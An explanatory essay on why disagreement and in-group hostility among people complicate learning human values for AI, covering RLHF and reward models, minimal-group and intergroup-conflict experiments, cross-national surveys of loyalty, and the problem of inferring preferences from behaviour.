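# Human value diversity and in-group conflict as obstacles to aligning advanced AI

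## Value learning and two kinds of disagreement

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Much of it relies on value learning, in which developers have an AI system infer what people value from their choices, judgments or statements instead of writing the values in by hand. The people who supply this evidence disagree. They also tend to favour their own groups, and some want other groups to lose. What an AI system would learn from them, and what it would then do, matters a good deal if the system is advanced, meaning capable enough to act widely and with little supervision.

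The case for value learning starts from the fact that a machine does what its program specifies, which may fit badly with what its makers meant. *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this problem as the motive for Nate Soares's paper "The Value Learning Problem", which discusses how to build a system that learns what to value. A more modest aim is to build a system that imitates people, but such a system can at best match them, as *What is ambitious value learning?* points out. The more ambitious hope is for a system that learns what people care about and then pursues it better than they could.

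### From comparisons to a score

The usual evidence in value learning is a person's choice of the better of two outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but it was unclear how to write a formula that would reward one. The researchers showed a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model, a neural network that scores each piece of behaviour, so that its scores predicted the person's choices. The robot's controller trained to raise its predicted score while the person continued to judge new clips. When the person could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data.

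Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to produce similar ones. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons, and fitted a reward model to the pairs. They then trained the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

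The most common kind of reward model uses a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding ten points to every score would not change them, so a score does not measure value in any absolute sense. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. It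 therefore treats disagreement between people as noise, even when two groups consistently want opposite things.

Labelers, the people who make the comparisons, often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for instance on an eight-point scale. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these marks to a plain win or loss before training. A labeler who slightly prefers an answer and one who finds the alternative intolerable then leave the same entry in the data.

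This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is now one of the methods developers use on a language model after its initial training. Lambert lists two others, training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF is most useful for tasks where the result can't be checked this way. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and then asked his readers which poem was better. That question has no correct answer, unlike "Who is the president of the United States?" RLHF therefore uses human preference in place of correctness on questions where people are free to disagree.

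### Whose values

A model trained on human preferences learns from the scores of a particular group of people, which may not represent the values of humanity as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly acknowledged this about their own system. Their labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the scores, because they wrote the labeling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had drawn those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

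Even within this narrow group, two labelers picked the same answer only about 73% of the time. To test how well the learned preferences carried over to other people, the team split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the labelers used for training to 69.6% on the held-out group. This suggests that the models did not overfit much to particular individuals, but it is much weaker evidence about the wider public, since all five groups were recruited through the same process, which selected partly for agreement with the researchers. Most comparisons also had only one labeler, so the data usually could not show where a second person would have chosen differently.

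Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once. They suggested training models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but acknowledged that such a model might still affect people outside the group.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that if "human values" means whatever all people want, the set is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. Under this definition, a single dissenter can exclude any item. A looser definition, "what most people want", favours majorities, while "what people want on average" requires a way to put different people's wishes on the same scale. Any method of aggregation, meaning a way to turn many people's values into one ranking, score or policy, settles in advance how much each person's wishes count. DeepMind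 (2020), introducing a paper on values and alignment, therefore held that technical work alone cannot settle which values to choose, and proposed looking for principles that treat people fairly and win wide support despite their differences.

### Two groups in one town

How serious this is depends on the kind of disagreement people have. In a town divided by a river, the Northbankers might want a theatre and the Southbankers a football ground, and the town might have the land and money for both. This is diversity, where people want different things that can all be had. An AI system planning for the town could still learn only the Northbankers' wishes because they answered more surveys, or it could build one compromise building that neither side would use. It can avoid both mistakes by keeping track of who wants what.

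Conflict is different because one side's gain is the other's loss. Better record-keeping does not remove it, and the remedy depends on the source of the conflict.

In a dry summer the reservoir cannot supply both the Northbank orchards and the Southbank laundries. Each group wants enough water for itself and doesn't mind the other having some. They are competing for something scarce, and a second reservoir would end the competition. Until someone builds one, the town needs a way to divide the water, and any division leaves somebody with less than they wanted.

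The Northbankers also keep a weekly holy day, and they want every shop in town to close for it, including those across the river. This is a demand about how others must live, though the Northbankers may wish their neighbours well and believe that a day of rest would do them good. More water would not help, nor would more money, except perhaps as payment for giving way. Evidence may not help much either. The Southbankers could prove that closing costs them a tenth of their trade, and the Northbankers could accept the figure and answer that trade is irrelevant. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes such disagreements as partly about which facts matter and how, so appealing to the facts cannot resolve them.

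Finally, a charity offers to build a clinic in Southbank at no cost to anyone in the town. Some Northbankers campaign against it because the Southbankers would benefit, and a few would pay to keep it from opening. Their preference is hostile because its object is another group's loss. Group psychology can address how common such preferences are and how they relate to ordinary loyalty.

In practice these motives mix, and a comparison does not record them. Suppose a labeler from Northbank sees two plans for the town and picks the one without the clinic. She may fear that the clinic will use scarce water, object on religious grounds to a treatment it offers, or want the Southbankers to go without a clinic. The training data contain the same entry in all three cases, and a reward model fitted to many such entries will score plans with the clinic lower. Yet the sensible responses differ. The town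 could address the first concern by finding more water and might negotiate over the second, but giving any weight to the third means treating harm to the Southbankers as a benefit.

### Miller's challenge and a reply

In the forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Geoffrey Miller (2022) raised the problem of divided interests with AI safety researchers. Miller is a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who works on evolutionary psychology. He called himself a relative newcomer to AI safety and thought it at least 70% likely that someone had already dealt with his question.

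He wrote that researchers seem to picture either a single user, such as the lone passenger in a self-driving car, or all 7.8 billion people at once, for whom the AI must not cause a catastrophe. Most situations fall between these two. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it cannot please all of them all the time. His other main example is an AI that gives tactical advice to an American platoon. The office that bought the system may want victory with few avoidable casualties, but the system would learn its preferences from the lieutenant and the sergeants. They all want to win and survive, but they differ in their careers, their families and the risks they will take. The battlefield also has a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians, whose interests may not be included in the system's training.

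Miller doubted that the technical proposals of the time could handle such cases. He had in mind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats learning as a game between one human and one robot, with the human's reward as the goal. He argued that the game theory probably becomes too complicated for any such system once many people with different aims can form factions and change sides. Miller offered no proof of this hunch, but his examples do show that "aligned" has no definite meaning in these settings until someone specifies whom the system should be aligned with.

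A commenter whom Miller addresses as Charlie accepted that humans oppose each other but denied that this makes alignment infeasible. He wrote that an ordinary product can serve whoever buys it, but his concern was with systems that research laboratories build knowing that the effect on the future will be huge. For those systems, he thought it was enough that the world could be better "in ways that would please almost everyone", such as by saving someone who is dying of cancer. He argued that wishes for dominance or killing may be impossible to satisfy all the time, so the AI should leave them aside and do the good things that are possible. In his proposal, the designers would start from their own notion of broad human values, helped by a random sample of paid online workers, and correct it by observing people.

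Miller agreed in principle but answered that points of agreement are getting harder to find on any issue that becomes politically polarised. He doubted that everyone would welcome an AI that invents treatments to extend life when people cannot agree to spend serious public money on the research. He added, without citing a survey, that billions of people regard mortality as natural and good, and might think such an AI evil. His funding example is weaker than it looks, because a voter can oppose paying for research and still accept the cure. Elsewhere in the thread, Miller himself gave evidence of some common ground, mentioning research on crime which suggests that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade.

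In the town, Charlie's reply works well for diversity, and for scarcity whenever the total can grow, but it can fail when preferences are hostile. Suppose each bank receives 10 units of water and a new well raises this to 20 each. A Northbanker who cares only about Northbank's share is better off. One who subtracts half of Southbank's share from her own also gains, moving from 5 to 10. But one who subtracts twice Southbank's share moves from −10 to −20, so the well leaves her worse off. The reply therefore holds under mild hostility but not intense hostility, and whether it holds for "almost everyone" depends on how many people are intensely hostile.

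Charlie would leave such people's impossible wishes unmet, and many readers will agree with him. But this is still a choice about whose values count, and in his proposal the designers make the initial version of that choice. Agreeing that a cure or a well would be good also doesn't settle who gets it first or who controls it.

The exchange leaves open whether a system can learn conflicting values accurately and combine them in a way that the conflicting groups would have reason to accept. It also leaves open whether a highly capable system would inherit the conflict. Knowledge and reflection might resolve much of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition rests on this hope. Under the proposal, an AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster. But a more capable system might instead pursue the same hostilities more skillfully.

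## What experiments show about group loyalty and hostility

Psychologists call the group a person counts as their own the in-group, and a group they count as other the out-group. In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than others in the same situation. Out-group hostility means wanting another group to be worse off, even if one ends up worse off too. The Northbankers who campaigned against a free clinic for Southbank were hostile in this sense, because they wanted the other bank to go without. Favouritism can look much the same from outside, since a Northbanker who gives a job to her neighbour also keeps it from a Southbanker, whether or not she cares that he missed out. Experimenters have spent more than fifty years trying to distinguish the two.

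### Groups based on almost nothing

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. His team planned to start with groups that meant almost nothing and add features one at a time until members began to discriminate. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported that people favoured their own group even before any features were added.

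FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a guide from a network that teaches open research methods, describes how the team grouped the participants, who were boys aged 14 and 15. The boys guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. They said the groups were based on the boys' answers, but they assigned the boys at random. No boy knew who else was in his group, so he could not act on existing friendships or quarrels.

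Each boy then divided money between two other boys, who were either both from his own group, both from the other group, or one from each. He could never give money to himself, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning notes. He chose from a payoff matrix, a table in which each column gives one possible pair of payments. The following columns illustrate how such a matrix separates a boy's possible aims.

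| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy from own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Boy from other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

A boy who wants the most money for everyone should choose column E, and so should a boy who only wants the most for his own group, since 19 is the highest figure in the top row. A boy who cares about equality should choose C. The only reason to choose A is to put his own group ahead of the other, and it gives his group-mate 12 fewer points than E.

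In the first series of experiments, the boys favoured their own group. The second series pitted three aims against each other: the largest total for both recipients, the largest profit for the boys' own group, and the largest lead over the other group. The total had no significant effect on their choices. Their own group's profit did have an effect, but the lead had the strongest, even when choosing it left their own group with less. These findings made the experiment famous, and researchers have since tried versions of it on language models.

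The boys in Tajfel's experiments risked nothing of their own, and the label was almost the only information they had, so their choices are limited evidence that a mere label produces hostility. They may also have favoured their own groups as their side of an arrangement, expecting the other boys to do the same. Later experiments partly support this reading. They suggest that people cooperate more with in-group members largely because they expect more in return from them, and that categorisation alone explains less than Tajfel's results seemed to imply.

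The effect is also modest when people's own money is at stake. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) pooled experiments on cooperation and found that people cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a person paired with an in-group member would cooperate more than a person paired with an outsider about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Tom Lane's later meta-analysis of 77 economics studies (2016) found significant discrimination in only about a third of the results. Discrimination was much stronger when participants divided money between two other people, as the boys in Tajfel's minimal group experiment did, than in other decisions. That experiment therefore seems to have used a setting that brings out unusually strong favouritism.

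### Helping one's own side without harming the other

A soldier who risks his life in an attack both helps his comrades and harms the enemy, so his action doesn't show which of the two he cared about. Older laboratory games of group conflict had the same problem, because the only way to help one's own side was to hurt the other. To separate the two motives, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, added an option to help one's own side without hurting the other.

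Their game has two groups of three players. Each player receives ten tokens and can keep them, at two units of money each, or put them into either of two pools. A token in the within-group pool pays one unit to every member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the between-group pool does the same, but also takes one unit from every member of the other group. The effects of using all ten tokens in one way are:

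| All ten tokens | Player | Each of two group-mates | Each of three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Within-group pool | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Between-group pool | 10 | 10 | −10 |

A selfish player keeps everything. A player who wants to help her group can use either pool at the same cost to herself, so the only added reason to choose the between-group pool is to hurt the opponents.

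Even at this price, hardly anyone paid to harm the other group. Players who contributed put almost all their tokens into the within-group pool. When the experimenters let group members talk to each other before playing, contributions to that pool rose, but contributions to the harmful pool did not. Players did contribute to the harmful pool in the older game, where it was the only one, so an observer who had seen only that game could easily have mistaken loyalty to their own group for aggression toward the other.

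A repeated version of the game tested whether a history of conflict changes this. Half of the groups first went through heightened conflict and half through peaceful coexistence. Conflict between the groups was significantly lower when members could help their own side without attacking the other.

Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other, so this evidence might not carry over to real rivals. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. These players were also reluctant overall to actively harm the other side, except when they opposed it on moral grounds. The researchers also devised a version in which players chose between helping only their own group and helping both. In this version, players who felt greater enmity toward the other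 group were more inclined to leave it out.

This last result helps to reconcile the game with Tajfel's matrices. The boys in his experiments widened the gap by giving the other group a smaller reward, and people seem much readier to withhold a benefit than to take something away. The distinction matters less to the people affected, since the Southbankers would go without their clinic either way.

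People's general attitude to others also affects how they play. In related experiments, participants whose other choices showed concern for others favoured their own group only if this did not hurt the out-group, while more self-interested participants did so either way. Concern for others therefore seems to limit the harm that people will accept for the sake of their group, but it does not remove their loyalty to it. Some people will pay to harm others, but results from the Halevy game suggest that they are a minority unless something more than group membership sets the sides against each other.

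### Robbers Cave

Competition may be that extra ingredient. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team took 22 boys of about eleven to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They kept the boys in two separate groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and let each group settle in. The team then announced a tournament with prizes for the winning side only. Within days the boys were trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help. Relations improved after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply.

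Sherif took this as evidence that groups become hostile when they compete for something only one can have, and friendly when they need each other. Tajfel and Turner (1979) accepted that such competition is often enough to cause group conflict but denied that it is necessary, since Tajfel's boys had discriminated without it. They also pointed out that conditions at the camp strongly favored conflict, because the camp authorities had officially arranged it, it dominated the groups' lives, and the rules required one group to lose.

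The most damaging criticism concerns a camp that Sherif ran the year before at Middle Grove, in New York State. The writer Gina Perry describes it in *The Lost Boys* (2018), drawing on his archive and interviews with former campers. The boys had time to make friends before the staff divided them into groups. The staff then tried to set the groups against each other, partly by secretly damaging the boys' belongings. The boys worked out that the adults were behind it and stayed on good terms, and Sherif called the study off. At Robbers Cave, he kept the two groups apart from the beginning.

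A single pair of groups is weak evidence, and the failure at Middle Grove makes it harder to treat Robbers Cave as showing what boys naturally do. I would put more weight on the contrast between the camps than on either alone.

 

Existing friendships between the two groups and a shared suspicion of the adults may have been enough to prevent the kind of conflict that the same researchers easily started among strangers.

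### How loyalty and hostility could have evolved together

It is not obvious why people would make sacrifices for their group, let alone take risks to fight another one. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) offered an evolutionary explanation. Parochial altruism combines a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group with hostility to other groups. Choi and Bowles argued that neither trait would survive alone, but that the two could have spread together by making war more common.

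One simulation modeled 20 groups of 26 adults. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant, which makes four types. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02 that all 26 members of her group share. Her own share is less than 0.001, so she would do better to stop contributing, whatever the others do. Parochial people miss out on the gains that tolerant people get from peaceful dealings with tolerant people in other groups. Selection within each group therefore works against both altruism and parochialism.

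Each generation, every group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by the tolerant share of the other, so 81% of meetings are peaceful when both groups are 90% tolerant, but only 25% are when both are half tolerant. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting, so a hostile meeting does not always lead to war. The chance of war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, who are the only people willing to fight.

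In a hypothetical hostile meeting between a group with 70% fighters and one with 50%, war follows 20% of the time and kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children fill the empty places. Otherwise, the war is a draw. Parochial altruism spreads through these victories. A fighter would leave more descendants by becoming tolerant or selfish, but his sacrifice helps a group in which many others are also fighters. Tolerant altruists don't fight, and parochial people who aren't altruists won't risk their lives, so neither type helps its group win wars.

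The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population occasionally moved from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years). Wars were most frequent when 40 to 70% of people were parochial altruists, because groups then differed most in strength.

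The explanation depends on how deadly ancestral war was. In the model's warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. An estimate based on archaeology and studies of foraging peoples was more than three times as high, so Choi and Bowles concluded that their model did not require implausible amounts of killing. Other researchers doubt that early foragers fought so much. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 cases of lethal aggression in 21 mobile foraging societies. More than half involved a lone killer, and most arose from accidents, personal or family disputes, or executions within the group. These figures show the kinds of killing but not the death rate, so they cannot directly refute the 3.6%. But they cast doubt on whether bands regularly fought each other as groups, which the model requires.

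Choi and Bowles also found fewer parochial altruists in their model when groups were larger, when more people moved between groups, or when fewer people on the losing side of a war died. They acknowledged that nobody has found genes of the kind they modelled, and that they had shown only how such a predisposition could have evolved if it exists. They also wrote that teaching and other social experience can readily redirect or override people's parochialism. The model describes one possible history and gives little reason to think that hostility to any particular group is fixed.

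### How much loyalty varies

Most of these experiments used small samples from a few countries. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries that contain 85% of the world's population. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine dividing $1,000, scaled to local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. One was someone close to them, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or ethnic background. The other was a random stranger from their country. Interviewers also asked respondents to divide the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

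The answers give an estimate of how much a person cares about one recipient relative to the other. Let a be the weight someone puts on the in-group member's welfare and b the weight on the stranger's. On a standard assumption about how the value of extra money declines, the in-group member's share will be

a / (a + b).

An even split means both people count equally, and the researchers call someone who always splits evenly a universalist. On average, respondents gave the closer person about 63%, which corresponds to a weight about 1.7 times the stranger's.

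Respondents varied widely around the average. About 26% split the money evenly every time, while 6% always gave everything to the closer person. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from around 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Yet differences between countries accounted for only 8.4% of the variation between respondents. Some of the remaining variation is surely measurement error, as the researchers acknowledge, but nationality is still a fairly weak predictor of how loyal someone is. Other experiments suggest that individual differences are partly stable, since some people who favour their own political party also favour their own side in meaningless laboratory groups.

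Demographic differences were small. Women shared about two percentage points more than men with the distant person, and younger people about two points more than older people. Graduates were more universalist in rich Western countries but less so in poorer ones, so education does not necessarily broaden people's loyalties everywhere. Universalists were more likely to favour immigration and action against inequality, but universalism explained very little about political views in low- and middle-income countries.

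The researchers asked half of the respondents what they would do if they acted on what they thought was morally right. The average share for the closer person fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good made no significant difference either. Many people evidently regard their favouritism as right, so a developer who collected moral judgments instead of preferences for value learning would get nearly the same bias.

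The money was hypothetical, but Balliet, Wu and De Dreu had found about the same amount of favouritism with real and hypothetical stakes. Confused answers were a bigger problem. In 11% of the decisions the respondent gave less to the closer person, and the researchers concluded that many of these answers were the wrong way round. They reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents, though most of their findings were very similar without this correction. The survey also can't distinguish hostility from indifference, because someone who gives the stranger nothing may want him to have nothing or may not care what he gets.

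People differ in what they value as well as in whom they favour. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981, and 76 countries have taken part more than once. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 value questions it asked in every round up to 2022. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Most of the change came from a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on questions of personal freedom.

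Values in some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. In other places, values moved in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap in acceptance between the two grew by half, even though both became roughly twice as rich.

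This trend may not continue, since the divergence slowed in later rounds and countries in the same region became more alike. The 40 questions are also just those asked in every round, and a different set might give another result. Within countries, there was no general trend towards more or less disagreement. Still, national values on these questions did not converge over four decades of trade, travel, mass media and growing wealth.

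People everywhere seem to favour those close to them. The average respondent favoured the closer person in all 60 countries of the universalism survey, and family received the most favourable treatment in 55 of them. People agree far less on how strong this preference should be, how far it should extend beyond family and friends, or how others ought to live. In the experiments, active harm to outsiders is less common than loyalty and depends more on circumstances, such as a contest or a moral quarrel. The largest differences in loyalty are between individuals rather than nations. The average respondents in Ethiopia and China were 20 percentage points apart, but someone who always splits the money evenly is 50 points away from a neighbour who gives the stranger nothing.

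## Learning values from people who act as members of a group

A value-learning system observes what a person does, not what she wants, so its developers need a rule that links the two. The standard rule is that people choose better options more often, though not every time:

P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a)).

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a. The reward, R(a), is how much she values the outcome of option a. β measures how closely her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the option she values most. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probability that she picks an option depends on how its reward compares with those of the other options. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier for reward models.

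The rule treats every mistake as a random slip. But people also repeat mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and a repeated mistake looks just like a preference. This makes group loyalty a hard case. Someone may favour her own side because she cares more about it, because she has a false picture of the other side, or because her own side is watching.

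### One split, three explanations

Suppose a Northbanker often has ten units of money to divide between her own bank of the river and Southbank. She usually gives 7 to Northbank and 3 to Southbank. Let x be the amount Northbank gets. One reward function that fits has her losing (x − 5)² points for an unequal split, while something else adds four points for every unit that goes to Northbank:

R(x) = 4x − (x − 5)².

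| Units to Northbank | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Chance at β = 1 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |
| Chance at β = 3 | under 0.1% | 5% | 91% | 5% | under 0.1% |

With enough observations, a system could learn these percentages very accurately. It still wouldn't know where the four points come from.

She may value Northbank more, so that a unit is worth four points more to her there. Or she may care equally about both banks but wrongly believe that the Southbankers are planning an attack, and that each unit they receive will do four points' worth of damage. Her reward is then −(x − 5)² − 4(10 − x), which is 40 points lower than before for every split, but only the differences between splits matter, as with a reward model's scores. Or she may care equally about both banks and fear no attack, but enjoy four points' worth of her neighbours'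 approval for each unit she keeps on their side of the river.

All three explanations give every split the same probability at any value of β, so watching her make the same choice another thousand times would not help. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, make the general point that different values can lead to the same behaviour. The explanations come apart only when her circumstances change. Her most likely gift to Northbank would then be:

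| Source of the four points | Belief corrected, neighbours watching | Belief uncorrected, choice secret |
|---|---|---|
| She values Northbank more | 7 | 7 |
| She wrongly fears Southbank | 5 | 7 |
| She wants her neighbours' approval | 7 | 5 |

Real motives are probably mixed. If two of the four points came from fear and two from loyalty, correcting her belief would move her from 7 to 6.

The difference matters once an AI system acts on what it has learned. A system that divided the town's budget 70–30 would give the loyal Northbanker what she wants. The frightened one would object to that split if she learned the truth, and the one who wants approval might be content with an even split if nobody blamed her for it.

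Both tests can mislead. She may not believe the correction. Her neighbours may approve of the 7–3 split only because they share the false belief, in which case correcting everyone would move her to 5 even if she only wanted approval. Secrecy may not remove the wish for approval, since people can imagine an audience. It also isn't clear that this wish is an error that should be removed. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* treats approval as one of the brain's innate rewards. If that is right, wanting approval is one of her values, but it concerns her own standing, so a system can learn little from it about how she wants Southbankers to fare.

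Fear and the wish for approval probably don't explain all favouritism. Some of it seems to reflect what people value. The boys in Tajfel's experiments favoured group-mates they couldn't identify, from whom they had little approval to gain, and respondents in the universalism survey favoured people close to them even when choosing between two equally good recipients.

### Why a preference for simple explanations fails

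A system might be able to separate these motives if it watched a person in every kind of situation. Armstrong and Mindermann went further and imagined a learner that already knows exactly what the person would do in any situation, which they call her policy. The learner has to split this policy into a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her skill, bias and error. The choice formula with its β is one possible planner.

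The split is never unique. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed policy, because a planner can output the same behaviour whatever the reward is. The Northbanker's choices are therefore compatible with wanting Southbank to be rich, wanting both banks to flood, or wanting nothing. An AI system that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a decent result, because whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

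Researchers usually avoid results of this kind by preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found that absurd explanations can be simpler than sensible ones by this measure.

Any explanation has to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, her only wish at each moment is to do exactly what she is about to do, and she always succeeds. Both need only the policy and a line or two of extra code. A sensible explanation needs more because it has to describe her particular errors. In one experiment on prices, the last digits of people's social security numbers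 affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values would have to specify the size of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is therefore more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove this and call it a conjecture. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is short.

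A further result does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and reliably picks what she wants least, leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the choice formula, this changes the signs of both β and R, and (−β)(−R) = βR. The reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. A Northbanker who blocks the Southbank clinic may want the Southbankers to suffer and be good at bringing it about, or she may wish them well and reliably choose what helps them least. The second reading is silly, but neither her behaviour nor Occam's razor rules it out.

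### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Since the same result applies to human observers, people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they could not have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

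For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want makes β positive and so rules out the reversed explanation. But it doesn't help explain the 7–3 split, because loyal, frightened and approval-seeking Northbankers are all fairly competent at pursuing what they want.

Separating those three requires an experiment, such as correcting her belief, and the assumption that the correction changed what she believes but not her values. The experiment is not enough without the assumption, because the policy given to Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already includes her behaviour after a correction, and the absurd explanations fit that behaviour too.

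How a person reaches a decision is another kind of evidence about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call a bet from Bob, a very confident opponent. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if they knew what each variable stood for. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a human brain. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but interpreting her behavior would require further assumptions.

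This approach is vulnerable when applied to group hostility because the assumptions it relies on may themselves differ between groups. Most people would agree that a man who walks into a glass door did not mean to, but they agree much less about whether a rival group is mistaken or malicious. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* reports that people who felt more threatened attributed worse motives to the other group but judged their own group's motives no differently. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

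If Northbankers supplied the assumptions, a system might treat Northbankers' hostility as an understandable mistake and Southbankers' hostility as what Southbankers really want. It would be fairer to apply the same test to both groups, such as how much their hostility falls when someone corrects their beliefs about each other. This would keep either side from judging its own hostility, though it would still favour the side whose beliefs are easier to correct.

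### How much hostility rests on false beliefs

People often misjudge how hostile the other side is. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, asked American Democrats and Republicans to read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for instance by making a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it and rated how much they themselves disliked it. The estimates were much higher than the actual ratings, by about the same amount for both parties.

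People seem to make this mistake even without a particular enemy in mind. Participants who read about parties called only "Party A" and "Party B" overestimated the other side's objections just as much. When the researchers reversed the stories, so that one party gave something up to benefit the other, participants predicted the other side's reaction accurately. People seem to exaggerate hostility because they recognise a contest, which fits the earlier evidence that competition sets groups against each other. In a version about men and women, women overestimated men's objections, but men's estimates of women's objections were not significantly wrong. The two groups made similar guesses, but women objected more strongly than men did, so men's guesses were closer to the truth.

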